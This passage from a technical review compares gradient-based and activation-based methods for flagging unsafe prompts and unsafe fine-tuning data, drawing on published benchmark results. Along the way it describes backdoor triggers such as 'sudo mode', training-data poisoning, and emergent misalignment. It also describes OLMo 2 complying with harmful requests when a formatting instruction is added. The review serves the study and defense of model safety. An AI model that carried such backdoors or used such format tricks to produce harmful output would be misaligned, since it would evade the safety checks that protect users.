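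None of these attacks was designed to lower the gradient score. Sheta and Masoudi do not study attackers who optimize against the score, so their results are not evidence that it resists deliberate evasion.

### Cost and current moderation models

Dedicated moderation models have improved since GradSafe's first comparison. Xin and colleagues tested several filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless prompts on matching topics, with no jailbreaks in either set.

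| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% |

GradSafe was still competitive on openly harmful requests, but Llama Guard caught almost as many of them with half the false alarms. GradSafe missed an average of 64% of prompts across the nine kinds of jailbreak in *SoK*. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter moderation model, missed 35% when it read only the prompt, and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, missed 28%. GradSafe gave fewer false alarms than either of them on harmless prompts written to look toxic, so part of its higher miss rate may come from a threshold that flags fewer prompts.

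*SoK* also covers Gradient Cuff, which uses a gradient's length instead of its direction. This length measures how strongly a loss based on refusal changes with the prompt, rather than with the model's parameters. Gradient Cuff let only 27% of the jailbreaks through, but it was among the slowest filters and flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions, more than any other filter tested.

Estimates of GradSafe's speed differ. In *SoK*, it added about as much delay as WildGuard but used more memory. Xin and colleagues measured it as roughly 1,450 times slower than Llama Guard, although they give the time per prompt as 40.67 seconds in one place and 40.67 milliseconds in another. Chiniya and colleagues report that their version adds only 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first word of an answer, which is surprisingly little given that it needs gradients for two replies. The results may depend more on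 the implementation than on the method, but computing gradients always requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass. It also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't run GradSafe on a closed model.

A detector that uses signals from the protected model can compete with a separate moderation model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes LADE, a detector that extracts a safety signal from Llama 3 8B. LADE averaged 96.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the moderation model WildGuard, and was 16 times faster. It did better than WildGuard on jailbreaks but worse on direct harmful requests.

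### When unsafe prompts are rare

All these test sets contain a far higher share of unsafe prompts than most services would receive. ToxicChat is the most realistic, because Lin, Wang and colleagues (*TOXICCHAT*, 2023) sampled real traffic and found that 7.1% of it was toxic. Even this share may be higher than usual, because the traffic came from a public demonstration of a new chatbot, which people may have been testing for weaknesses.

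GradSafe's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was about 1.7%, calculated from its published precision (0.753) and recall (0.667). With that recall, it caught about 244 of the 366 unsafe prompts. These made up 75.3% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 324 prompts, including about 80 of the test set's 4,717 harmless ones.

If one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe and both rates stayed the same, 100,000 prompts would give these results:

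| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe prompts | 67 | 33 |
| 99,900 harmless prompts | 1,694 | 98,206 |

Precision would fall from 75% to 3.8%, which means about 25 false alarms for every unsafe prompt caught. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one harmless prompt in 1,500, with recall unchanged.

At its published threshold, GradCoo would do slightly worse, despite its higher AUPRC. It catches 78% of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat but flags 2.4% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 3.1% at the lower base rate. AUPRC summarizes performance across all thresholds at the test set's share of unsafe prompts, so a detector with a higher AUPRC isn't necessarily better at a particular threshold when unsafe prompts are rarer.

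Labeling errors would not change the result much. Lin and colleagues used an automatic filter to label the prompts that looked clearly harmless, and the filter missed one of 48 toxic prompts in a trial. At that rate, at most about eight of GradSafe's 80 false alarms would really be unsafe prompts.

Moderation models have the same problem. *RSafe* (2025) cites a false-alarm rate of 4.0% for Llama Guard 3 on an internal benchmark. If one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, a filter with that rate would have a precision of only 2.4%, even if it caught every unsafe prompt. This doesn't mean GradSafe is the better filter, because the benchmarks differ.

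Blocking every flagged prompt would therefore mostly affect innocent users. A service could instead send the flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check. In the example, that check would run on only 1,761 of the 100,000 prompts, but it could not catch the 33 unsafe ones that GradSafe missed. A first filter also has to process every prompt, which favours detectors that don't need a backward pass.

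## Flagging unsafe training data by gradient similarity

Unlike a prompt filter, which must judge each request almost at once, a team screening training data can take hours and sees the answers as well as the requests. The team typically starts with a few dozen known harmful examples, such as dangerous requests with full answers. It then ranks a fine-tuning set of many thousands of examples by their gradient similarity to these references, and inspects or removes the ones at the top. A moderation model could also screen the data, but Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, argue that these models take a lot of computation to train and only cover the categories their developers defined in advance. With gradient similarity, a team can cover a new category, such as gender bias, by choosing reference examples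 for it instead of training a new classifier.

### Scoring against known harmful examples

The basic score works like LESS. Let g be the gradient of a training example, h₁ to h_M the gradients of the M reference examples, and P the random projection that compresses them. The score is the average cosine:

score(g) = (1/M) Σⱼ cos(Pg, Phⱼ)

This average favours examples that slightly resemble every reference over those that closely resemble one. With 30 references, a training example with a cosine of 0.6 to one and 0 to the rest scores 0.02. A harmless example with a cosine of 0.05 to all of them scores 0.05 and ranks higher. Taking the highest cosine instead would fix this case, but a single odd reference could then cause many false alarms.

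Pan and colleagues presented a method called DABUF in a paper they first posted in February 2025 and later revised. In their test, they hid 97 or 65 unsafe examples among 41,573 benign ones, so the unsafe examples made up 0.23% or 0.16% of the two groups combined. They also added unsafe requests with safe answers, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognizing dangerous requests.

When unsafe examples are this rare, a detector that catches all 97 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the benign examples has a precision of only 19%. With 10,000 benign examples, its precision would be 49%.

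### How ordinary tokens dilute the signal

Most tokens in a harmful text are not harmful. Pan and colleagues distinguish the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from neutral ones, such as stop words and harmless facts, which any fluent text needs. A text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the neutral tokens can account for most of it.

Suppose every token has a gradient of length 1. An unsafe text has 5 critical tokens, whose gradients all point in one unsafe direction, and 100 neutral tokens. Each neutral token's gradient has a component of 0.1 along a direction common to fluent text, and the rest of it is at right angles to everything else. The text's gradient, which is the sum of its token gradients, has components of 5 in the unsafe direction and 10 in the common direction, and a total length of about 15. The gradients of two such texts have a cosine similarity of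 0.56, of which the neutral tokens contribute 0.45 and the critical tokens only 0.11.

A harmless text of 400 neutral tokens has a cosine of 0.60 with the unsafe reference, so it outranks the second unsafe text. If the team could remove the neutral tokens' contribution from the reference, the harmless text would score 0 and the second unsafe text 0.33. Removing that contribution from the second unsafe text as well would raise its score to 1.

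The revised method, denoised representation attribution (DRA), therefore reduces the noise from neutral tokens in both the training examples and the references. It can work with either gradients or hidden states. Pan and colleagues report that it made attribution methods significantly better at finding jailbreak data and gender bias, and that it outperformed the best existing detectors, most of which were moderation models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also identifies noisy gradients as a problem, but addresses it by analysing the model's internal representations and their gradients.

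Denoising might also make a score less sensitive to answer format, since list numbers and stock openings are neutral tokens too. But some harmful answers have no critical tokens. For example, "Yes, that would work" is harmful only as a reply to certain questions, so a method that looks for unsafe words in the answer would find none to keep.

### Detection without refusals in the data

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for data attribution in language models, tested a wider range of detectors. Its safety tasks follow a similar design to the one above. Each training set mixed 10,000 ordinary conversations with unsafe examples from one of three sources: 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response (requests from XSTest with model answers) or 70 from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. *DATE-LM* fine-tuned three models on each mixture: Pythia with 1 billion parameters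 and Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion. The reference sets contained 30 further unsafe examples from ToxicChat, 10 from XSTest-response and 30 from JailbreakBench.

They call this the homogeneous setting. In the heterogeneous setting, they also added between 66 and 121 safe examples that resemble the unsafe ones in style, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers often include such examples to make a model safer, so filtering them out could make it less safe.

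The table gives AUPRC averaged over the three sources. A random ranking would score about 0.01. Rep-Sim is the cosine between the last-layer activations at the last token of each text, and it uses no gradients.

| Detector | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.269 | 0.253 |
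| Gradient cosine, Llama 1B | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| LESS, Llama 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Dot product, Llama 1B | 0.550 | 0.302 |
| EKFAC influence, Llama 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Gradient cosine, Llama 8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS, Llama 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Dot product, Llama 8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Rep-Sim, Llama 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |

In the homogeneous setting, LESS did better than some moderation models but worse than the two best. GradSafe, applied to training examples, averaged 0.546. Cosine scores beat dot products on average for all three models in both settings, but with the 8-billion-parameter model on ToxicChat, the dot product scored 0.470 and the cosine 0.280.

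All three gradient methods scored lower on average with Llama 8B than with Llama 1B. On JailbreakBench, the dot product's score fell from 1.000 to 0.274. Jiao and colleagues don't explain the drop. The batch size also fell from 4 to 1 for the larger model, so model size may not be the cause.

Results varied widely between the sources, which the averages don't show. On JailbreakBench, every gradient method was nearly perfect with both small models, and slightly better than WildGuard. On ToxicChat, no gradient method scored above 0.39 with a small model, while WildGuard scored 0.56. Jiao and colleagues suggest that JailbreakBench was easy because its data are highly structured. The references also came from the same source as the hidden examples, so they shared that structure. A team looking for a new kind of harm would rarely have references that match it so closely.

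### Mistaking refusals for harm

The gradient methods' scores fell sharply when Jiao and colleagues added refusals, while the best moderation models' scores barely changed. The top 100 examples that the gradient methods selected included many of these refusals. The researchers conclude that attribution methods are very sensitive to similarities in style, even when the intent differs.

We can estimate how much of the result style could explain by considering a hypothetical detector that recognizes every JailbreakBench example but can't distinguish harmful answers from refusals. On the heterogeneous version, it would rank the 70 unsafe examples and 100 safe ones at the top in random order, for an AUPRC of about 70/170, or 0.41. On the homogeneous version, its AUPRC would be 1. The next table compares this detector with the heterogeneous results, giving the range over the three models.

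| Source | Style-only detector | Gradient cosine | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.60 | 0.22–0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
| XSTest-response | 0.35 | 0.60–0.77 | 0.62–0.74 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.41 | 0.40–0.53 | 0.11–0.60 |

On JailbreakBench, gradient cosine was hardly better than style alone, so its perfect scores in the homogeneous setting are weak evidence that it detects harm. On XSTest-response, it clearly distinguished harmful answers from refusals. On ToxicChat, it did poorly even without the refusals, probably because real users' prompts vary too much for 30 references to represent them.

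Two irregularities in the published scores call for some caution. With Pythia on ToxicChat, the AUPRC of gradient cosine rose from 0.106 to 0.362 after harmless examples were added. Adding harmless examples to a fixed ranking can never raise its AUPRC, so the model must have changed too, presumably because the researchers fine-tuned it on the new mixture. GradSafe's scores are identical to three decimals in both settings for all three sources. This would require practically every added refusal to rank below all the unsafe examples, which is hard to believe of a method designed to react to dangerous requests, so its apparent robustness is doubtful.

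The heterogeneous setting controls for format better than the homogeneous one, but only partly. Its refusal examples contain requests similar in style and topic to the harmful ones, so a detector that responds only to the request will fail. But the answers still differ in layout. In the two examples that Jiao and colleagues print, the harmful answer begins a numbered list of steps, while the refusal is a short paragraph that starts with an apology. A detector that favored numbered lists would classify this pair correctly. A full test would also need harmless lists on similar topics, as in the design described earlier for separating harm from format.

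The results also don't prove that style caused the gradient methods' mistake, because the refusals repeat the topic of the request, and gradients can reflect topic too. Either way, the mistake suggests that the scores don't accurately measure the effect of training on compliance. Training on a refusal should make a model less likely to comply with similar requests, so an accurate score would put refusals near the bottom.

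The score by He and colleagues described earlier addresses this weakness by subtracting similarity to refusals. But *DATE-LM* averages similarity to unsafe references only, so its results don't show how well this subtraction would work.

### What searching a training set costs

Jiao and colleagues also measured how many hours each method took to search about 10,000 examples on one A6000 graphics processor.

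| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product or cosine | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| LESS | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| DataInf | 1 | 10 | – |
| EKFAC influence | 4 | 12 | – |

DataInf and EKFAC were too demanding to run on the largest model. LESS took about 3.2 seconds per example on that model, so a set of a million examples would take around 900 hours. The benchmark takes its gradients from models already fine-tuned on the mixed data, and fine-tuning the largest model takes another 24 hours before the search begins.

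Once a team has stored the compressed gradients, it can search them again using new references with little extra computation, as long as it keeps using the same model. In the benchmark on Llama 1B, EKFAC, which also accounts for curvature, took almost ten times as long as plain gradient cosine and had a lower average AUPRC in both settings.

### Retraining without the flagged examples

Removing the examples that a good detector flags should also make the model safer. Jiao and colleagues tested this only in the homogeneous setting. For each of four methods, they removed the 30 training examples it ranked highest and fine-tuned the model again. GPT-4o then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5. The table shows the published rates averaged over the three sources.

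| Training data | Pythia 1B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| Without Rep-Sim's 30 | 38% | 42% | 61% |
| Without GradSafe's 30 | 39% | 41% | 60% |
| Without WildGuard's 30 | 45% | 44% | 57% |
| Without LESS's 30 | 35% | 37% | 50% |
| Without any unsafe examples | 33% | 37% | 50% |

Removing the examples chosen by LESS gave the lowest attack success rate in all nine combinations of model and source. With Llama 8B, Rep-Sim was almost perfect at detecting unsafe examples (0.989, against 0.627 for LESS), but removing the 30 examples it ranked highest hardly changed the model's behaviour. Removing the top 30 from LESS lowered the attack success rate by 12 points, as much as leaving out all the unsafe data. Jiao and colleagues note that this agrees with Pan and colleagues' earlier retraining results.

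The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Removing the 30 examples Rep-Sim chose raised Llama 8B's attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 60% to 74%. Almost all of them must have been unsafe, given Rep-Sim's AUPRC of 0.980 there, and it's hard to see why removing them would make the model so much worse. Random variation in training is a more likely reason, and averaging over five sets of answers, as the researchers did, doesn't remove it. On ToxicChat, removing the examples LESS chose even made the model safer than removing all 97 unsafe ones (23% against 32%).

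The test was also small. Every published percentage is consistent with 30, 10 and 30 test prompts, each answered five times. The reference sets are the same sizes, so the test prompts may be the reference prompts. If they are, LESS was used to find training examples that affect the test prompts, while WildGuard did not use those prompts. This can't fully explain LESS's result, because Rep-Sim used the same references and did worse. But a new set of harmful prompts would be a fairer test of whether the model had become safer in general.

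Average ratings on the five-point scale favour LESS less clearly. It had the best average, or shared it, in six of the nine combinations.

### Harmful text and harmful effects

The retraining results suggest that finding harmful text is a different task from finding text that makes the model harmful, and that a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

For the first task, the label is the right standard, because a company may have to remove illegal or abusive material whether or not it affects the model. The best moderation models found such material most reliably in *DATE-LM*, because they stayed accurate when refusals were present. A gradient score can help with kinds of harm that those models don't cover, but it will produce false alarms. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, matched harmless-looking training data to harmful examples by gradient and found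 that the closest matches included many lists and mathematics questions. Gradient matching could therefore flag a lot of ordinary homework and how-to advice, so somebody has to read each flagged example before calling it harmful.

For the second task, human labels can be wrong in both directions. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports that fine-tuning sets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety without looking harmful. Deliberate poisoning is an extreme case. The cosine score GAS was good at finding poisoned examples, including some ordinary-looking film reviews, but a test based on human labels would count flagging those reviews as an error. Conversely, a hateful text may have no effect on a model that has already learned to produce similar text from other data.

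The choice of reference also matters. To learn why a model gave a harmful answer, one would naturally use that answer as the reference. But when Jiao and colleagues used Pythia's own unsafe responses instead of the answers in the dataset, every gradient method dropped below 0.01 on XSTest-response and JailbreakBench, no better than random. They attribute this to noisy gradients. This is plausible because, when a model samples answers from its own probabilities, the gradients of the loss on those answers average to exactly zero over all possible answers. Keeping only the unsafe answers leaves some signal, but it is weak when the model gives such answers most of the time.

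But the low scores may be partly due to the test itself. Pythia gave an unsafe response to 62% of the XSTest prompts after training on the ordinary conversations alone, and to 74% after training with the unsafe examples added. So most of its unsafe responses probably had causes other than those examples. A method that correctly identified those causes would still have scored poorly, because the test counts only the added unsafe examples as correct answers.

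Sometimes no small group of training examples may be responsible for a behaviour. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes attempts to remove habits that the open model OLMo acquires in fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the word "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents, chosen by attribution methods, didn't make the model say this any less. For most behaviours, no attribution method did better than removing documents at random. Training only on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems, reproduced most of the general habits, so these must depend very little on the documents that appear to teach them.

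Filtering is more likely to work when the cause is concentrated. An experiment in the same post mixed data known to cause misbehaviour into harmless data. A language model judge was best at finding the harmful data, which suggests that the examples that caused harm in that case were also the ones with harmful text. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* also reports that retraining without the examples its method flagged significantly reduced a harmful behaviour.

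In theory, a score for harmful effects should keep the sign and size of the gradient, as the dot product does, because both help determine what a training step does. But cosine did better in *DATE-LM*'s retraining experiment, which used a task related to the safety task. *DATE-LM* didn't test retraining after removal by dot product in the safety task itself. In the related task, it trained models on false facts, such as that an Italian cheese came from Canada, then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each false answer and retrained the models. It tested them on questions that had always produced the false answer before. Llama 8B still gave the false answer 32.5% of the time after removal by dot product, compared with 1% after removal by cosine. Cosine also did better with both smaller models.

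A team that wants to change a model's behaviour could therefore use a cosine score to choose which training examples to remove, then retrain without them to check the effect. It should compare the result with a model retrained after removing the same number of random examples, repeat both with several random seeds, and test on harmful prompts that weren't used in the ranking. It should also run the test with refusals in the training data, because if the score ranks those highly, removing the top-ranked examples could make the model less safe. The *DATE-LM* retraining test could not detect this problem because its training data contained no added refusals.

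## Whether activations detect unsafe data as well as gradients

Removing the examples that LESS, a gradient-based method, ranked highest made models safer in the *DATE-LM* retraining test, but comparing activations takes much less compute and often finds harmful text more reliably. An activation comparison runs each text through the model once and keeps the vector from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. It then ranks training examples by how similar their vectors are to those of known harmful examples. This requires no loss or backward pass. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, while a full gradient has about 8 billion.

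### The case for activations

A linear layer's gradient is the product of an error and an activation, so comparing gradients already includes comparing activations. The argument for using activations alone is that they carry most of the information about what a text says, while the error mainly adds noise. Activations also don't depend on the loss, so they avoid the problems with outliers and low-loss examples described earlier.

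Rep-Sim, the activation score in *DATE-LM*, detected unsafe data better than any gradient method on Llama 8B, even after Jiao and colleagues added refusals. With refusals, it also did best on Llama 1B, with an AUPRC of 0.597 against 0.510 for gradient cosine. Pythia was the only model on which a gradient method did slightly better, with LESS scoring 0.515 against 0.498 for Rep-Sim.

Jiao and colleagues also used the scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, then measured the trained model's accuracy. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and RDS+ is a weighted version of Rep-Sim. Compute figures are relative to random selection.

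| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| Rep-Sim | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation among the three random selections, which differed from each other by up to 1.5 points. But the gradient methods used almost twice as much compute as the activation methods and never beat the random average.

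### What activations leave out

The error signal describes how the model's prediction has to change to fit an example. A score that leaves it out can't show whether training on the example would change the model. If a model already gives a particular harmful answer, training on another copy of that answer will change the model little, but the copy's activations will still closely match those of a harmful reference. This may be why removing the examples that Rep-Sim ranked highest had so little effect on Llama 8B, although nearly all of them must have been unsafe.

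Gradients also did better at tracing the false facts in *DATE-LM*, which Jiao and colleagues used so that a method couldn't succeed by matching words. With Pythia, gradient cosine ranked 49% of the relevant examples in its top 50, and Rep-Sim ranked 38%. The gap shrank to three points with Llama 1B and disappeared with Llama 8B, where both methods found about 63%.

### Harmful examples and backdoors

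Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence against gradients in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Each query was a harmful request with a harmful answer, and the correct results were the 20 harmful training examples.

Llama 2 complied with 0.5% of new harmful requests after training on harmless data alone, and with 90% after training on the mixture. These labels are more trustworthy than most because the harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused that increase.

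The table gives the results for 230 harmless examples. "First" is how often the top-ranked example was harmful, and "top 20" is the share of the top 20 that were harmful. Guessing would score 8% on both. LiSSA, like DataInf, approximates influence functions.

| Method | Llama 2, first | Llama 2, top 20 | Mistral, first | Mistral, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.1% | 13% | 21% | 11% |
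| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| DataInf | 7% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Activation similarity | 98% | 51% | 96% | 16% |

Activation similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but with Mistral only about three of the 20 top-ranked examples were harmful. A team that wants to remove all the harmful data would care more about the number of harmful examples in the top 20.

The dot product's 0.1% on Llama 2 is far below chance, so it must have systematically ranked some harmless examples too high. For a question about insider trading, both the dot product and LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Outlier gradients cause this kind of mistake. Li and colleagues did not test gradient cosine, so their results don't show how much of the failure normalizing the gradients would fix.

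They also tested backdoors. Their training data paired harmful requests with refusals, except that requests ending in a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" were paired with compliant answers. The correct results for a query were the training examples with the same trigger. With five triggers in the data, activation similarity ranked a correct example first for 100% of queries on Llama 2 and 96% on Mistral, compared with 43% and 20% for the dot product.

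This test suits activations because the trigger is part of the text, so a keyword search could find it too. Examples with any of the five triggers also train the model to comply with harmful requests, so an example with a different trigger may have contributed to the behaviour even though the test counts it as an error.

### Why the gradient scores failed

Li and colleagues give three explanations:

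- **Damping.** If the training loss has significant curvature in only a few directions, the damping constant dominates, and the influence score becomes almost a plain dot product. That would explain why LiSSA and the dot product gave nearly identical results. It also means that the experiment says little about more accurate influence functions.
- **Convergence.** The theory assumes that training has reached a minimum. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of the gradient methods was low and unstable, while activation similarity stayed accurate.
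- **Parameter changes.** Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. Li and colleagues conclude that parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour.

The third explanation considers only the length of the change, but influence scores also use its direction. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, almost exactly the distance between the ends of two perpendicular steps of length 0.13. The harmful and harmless data therefore moved the parameters in very different directions, and a gradient comparison is meant to use this difference.

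Another explanation, from Vitel and Chhabra, is that Li and colleagues averaged the scores over all layers, as these methods do by default. In their own experiments, Vitel and Chhabra often got much better results by choosing particular layers or combining scores by vote. But they were looking for wrong labels in classification data, and they did not repeat the tests on harmful data or backdoors. Rerunning those tests with cosine similarity, separate layers and voting could settle the question. Normalizing alone may not be enough, since gradient cosine was still far behind Rep-Sim on Llama 8B in *DATE-LM*.

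### Using a concept as the query

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines activations and gradients. It argues that a single test example specifies a behaviour poorly, because the example's gradient reflects everything in the text, including wording and side topics. The method replaces the example with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept such as "evil".

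The direction can come from a probe, a simple model that separates activations with the concept from those without it. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally with one recognizable meaning.

Let v be the concept's direction at some layer and a the activation there, so v · a measures how strongly the concept is present. Let c be the derivative of v · a with respect to the model's parameters, computed on a test input. Concept Influence puts c in the place of the query's loss gradient:

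−cᵀ H⁻¹ g

Training moves the parameters opposite to g, so with this sign a positive score means training on the example would strengthen the concept. The method still needs a test input to compute c, but the score no longer depends on how well the model predicts each word of one particular answer.

Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores from this one:

1. They replace the curvature matrix H with the identity matrix, which leaves −c · g.
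2. They write both gradients in terms of the chosen layer. Let J be the derivative of the layer's activation with respect to the parameters, and e the error signal at that layer. The score is then −vᵀ(J_test J_trainᵀ)e. Replacing the matrix in brackets with the identity leaves −v · e, which measures whether training would push the activation towards the concept.
3. They replace −e with the activation for the training answer minus the activation for the answer the model would give now. The result, v · (a_train − a_own), is called Projection Difference.
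4. They drop the model's own answer, which leaves v · a_train. This is called Vector Filter.

Both scores are described as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The derivation doesn't bound the error from any of these steps, and the third step is a plausible substitution, not an exact result. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether these scores, which take less compute, are good enough.

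The last step removes the only remaining information about what the model has yet to learn. Suppose one training answer scores 0.9 on the concept, and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 0.8. For a second prompt, the training answer scores 0.5 and the model's own answer scores 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, by 0.9 to 0.5. The second example would change the model more, and Projection Difference ranks it higher, by 0.5 to 0.1, because that method subtracts the score of the model's own answer.

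### Accuracy and speed of the approximations

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to math problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the training examples, retrained without the highest or lowest ranked ones, and had a language model rate the retrained models for "evil" and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

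Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture.

The activation-based scores, which take little compute, also beat ordinary influence functions when the bad data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with opinions and medical advice. On the wrong mathematics solutions, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. This makes sense because a wrong calculation doesn't look evil and its effect only appears in what the model learns from it, so a method that examines the text alone is likely to miss it.

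The next table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4× |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0× |
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1.0× |

The times for the two gradient methods exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. Projection Difference spends most of its time generating the model's own answers.

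Vector Filter did best on a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant, where about 2% to 3% of the conversations are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on just the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Part of the safety gain may come from training on less data, because the model became less safe as the amount of data increased.

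### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Most of the experiments so far added harmful data on purpose. Goodfire instead studied a problem that arose during the ordinary preference training of OLMo 2, an open model. In preference training, each example consists of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and the model learns to favour the accepted response.

Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused most of them but often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the prompt added "no more than 50 words". The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

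Goodfire's method compares differences between activations, all computed with the model from before preference training. For each prompt that shows the problem, it subtracts the average activation for the old refusal from the average activation for the new, harmful response. It averages these differences over 150 prompts to get the probe. For each training example, it subtracts the rejected response's activation from the accepted response's, then ranks the examples by the cosine between this difference and the probe.

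Taking the difference between the activations for the accepted and rejected responses restores some of the information that a simple activation comparison lacks. Swapping the two responses reverses both what the model learns and the sign of the difference. Consistent with this, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused in the five highest-ranked examples, while the roles were reversed in the five lowest-ranked. The score still doesn't account for how strongly the model already prefers one response, which affects the size of the training step.

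After Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 training examples and repeated preference training, the model gave 63% fewer harmful responses. Switching the accepted and rejected responses in those examples instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. This suggests that many of the pairs had the wrong response marked as accepted. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out all pairs that involved the four most problematic models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

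Activation differences can also predict the effects of training. Sun, Conmy and Engels used them in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* to predict how preference training would change the values that OLMo 3 expresses. Their predictions, made without training the model, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

### How fair the comparison with gradients was

Goodfire compared its probe with a version of LESS adapted to preference training, and with a ranking by GPT-5-mini, which rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. When each method removed 30,000 examples, the probe reduced the behaviour most. At the smallest number of removals, both LESS and GPT-5-mini did better than the probe.

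Goodfire kept many conditions the same across the three methods. It used each method to remove the same numbers of examples from the same dataset, then retrained from the same starting model and tested the results on the same 120 prompts. The probe and LESS also used the same 150 prompts to define the behaviour.

The language model wasn't given those prompts. Its instructions covered only toxicity, although adding a question about following instructions didn't improve its results. The probe also had a small advantage, because Goodfire chose its layer using the same 120 prompts that it later used to compare the methods. To choose the layer, Goodfire added the probe to the model's activations at different layers and checked how often the model then complied.

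Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts. For each of 8,000 candidate prompts, Goodfire generated 100 responses with the formatting instruction and 100 without it from each of the two versions of the model. GPT-5-mini then rated all 3.2 million responses. LESS relied on the same search, so the probe is still cheaper than LESS, but it isn't necessarily cheaper than GPT-5-mini for someone who still has to find the prompts.

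Activations also did better in the experiment with deliberately mixed data in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. The researchers combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, then retrained the model.

| Method | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
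|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EKFAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation change | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0% |

The activation-change method compares how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on each document with how it shifted them on the test questions. It removed slightly less of the risky advice than EKFAC but reduced misalignment much more. In *DATE-LM*, a gradient method had the larger effect on behaviour despite finding less of the unsafe data. So neither family of methods is consistently better at finding the examples that most affect behaviour.

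### How much the methods agree

If gradient and activation scores ranked examples in much the same way, a team could simply use the cheaper one. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found that they do not. They compared 12 methods from four families:

- four based on gradients
- three based on the model's own activations or attention patterns
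- two that use separate text-embedding models
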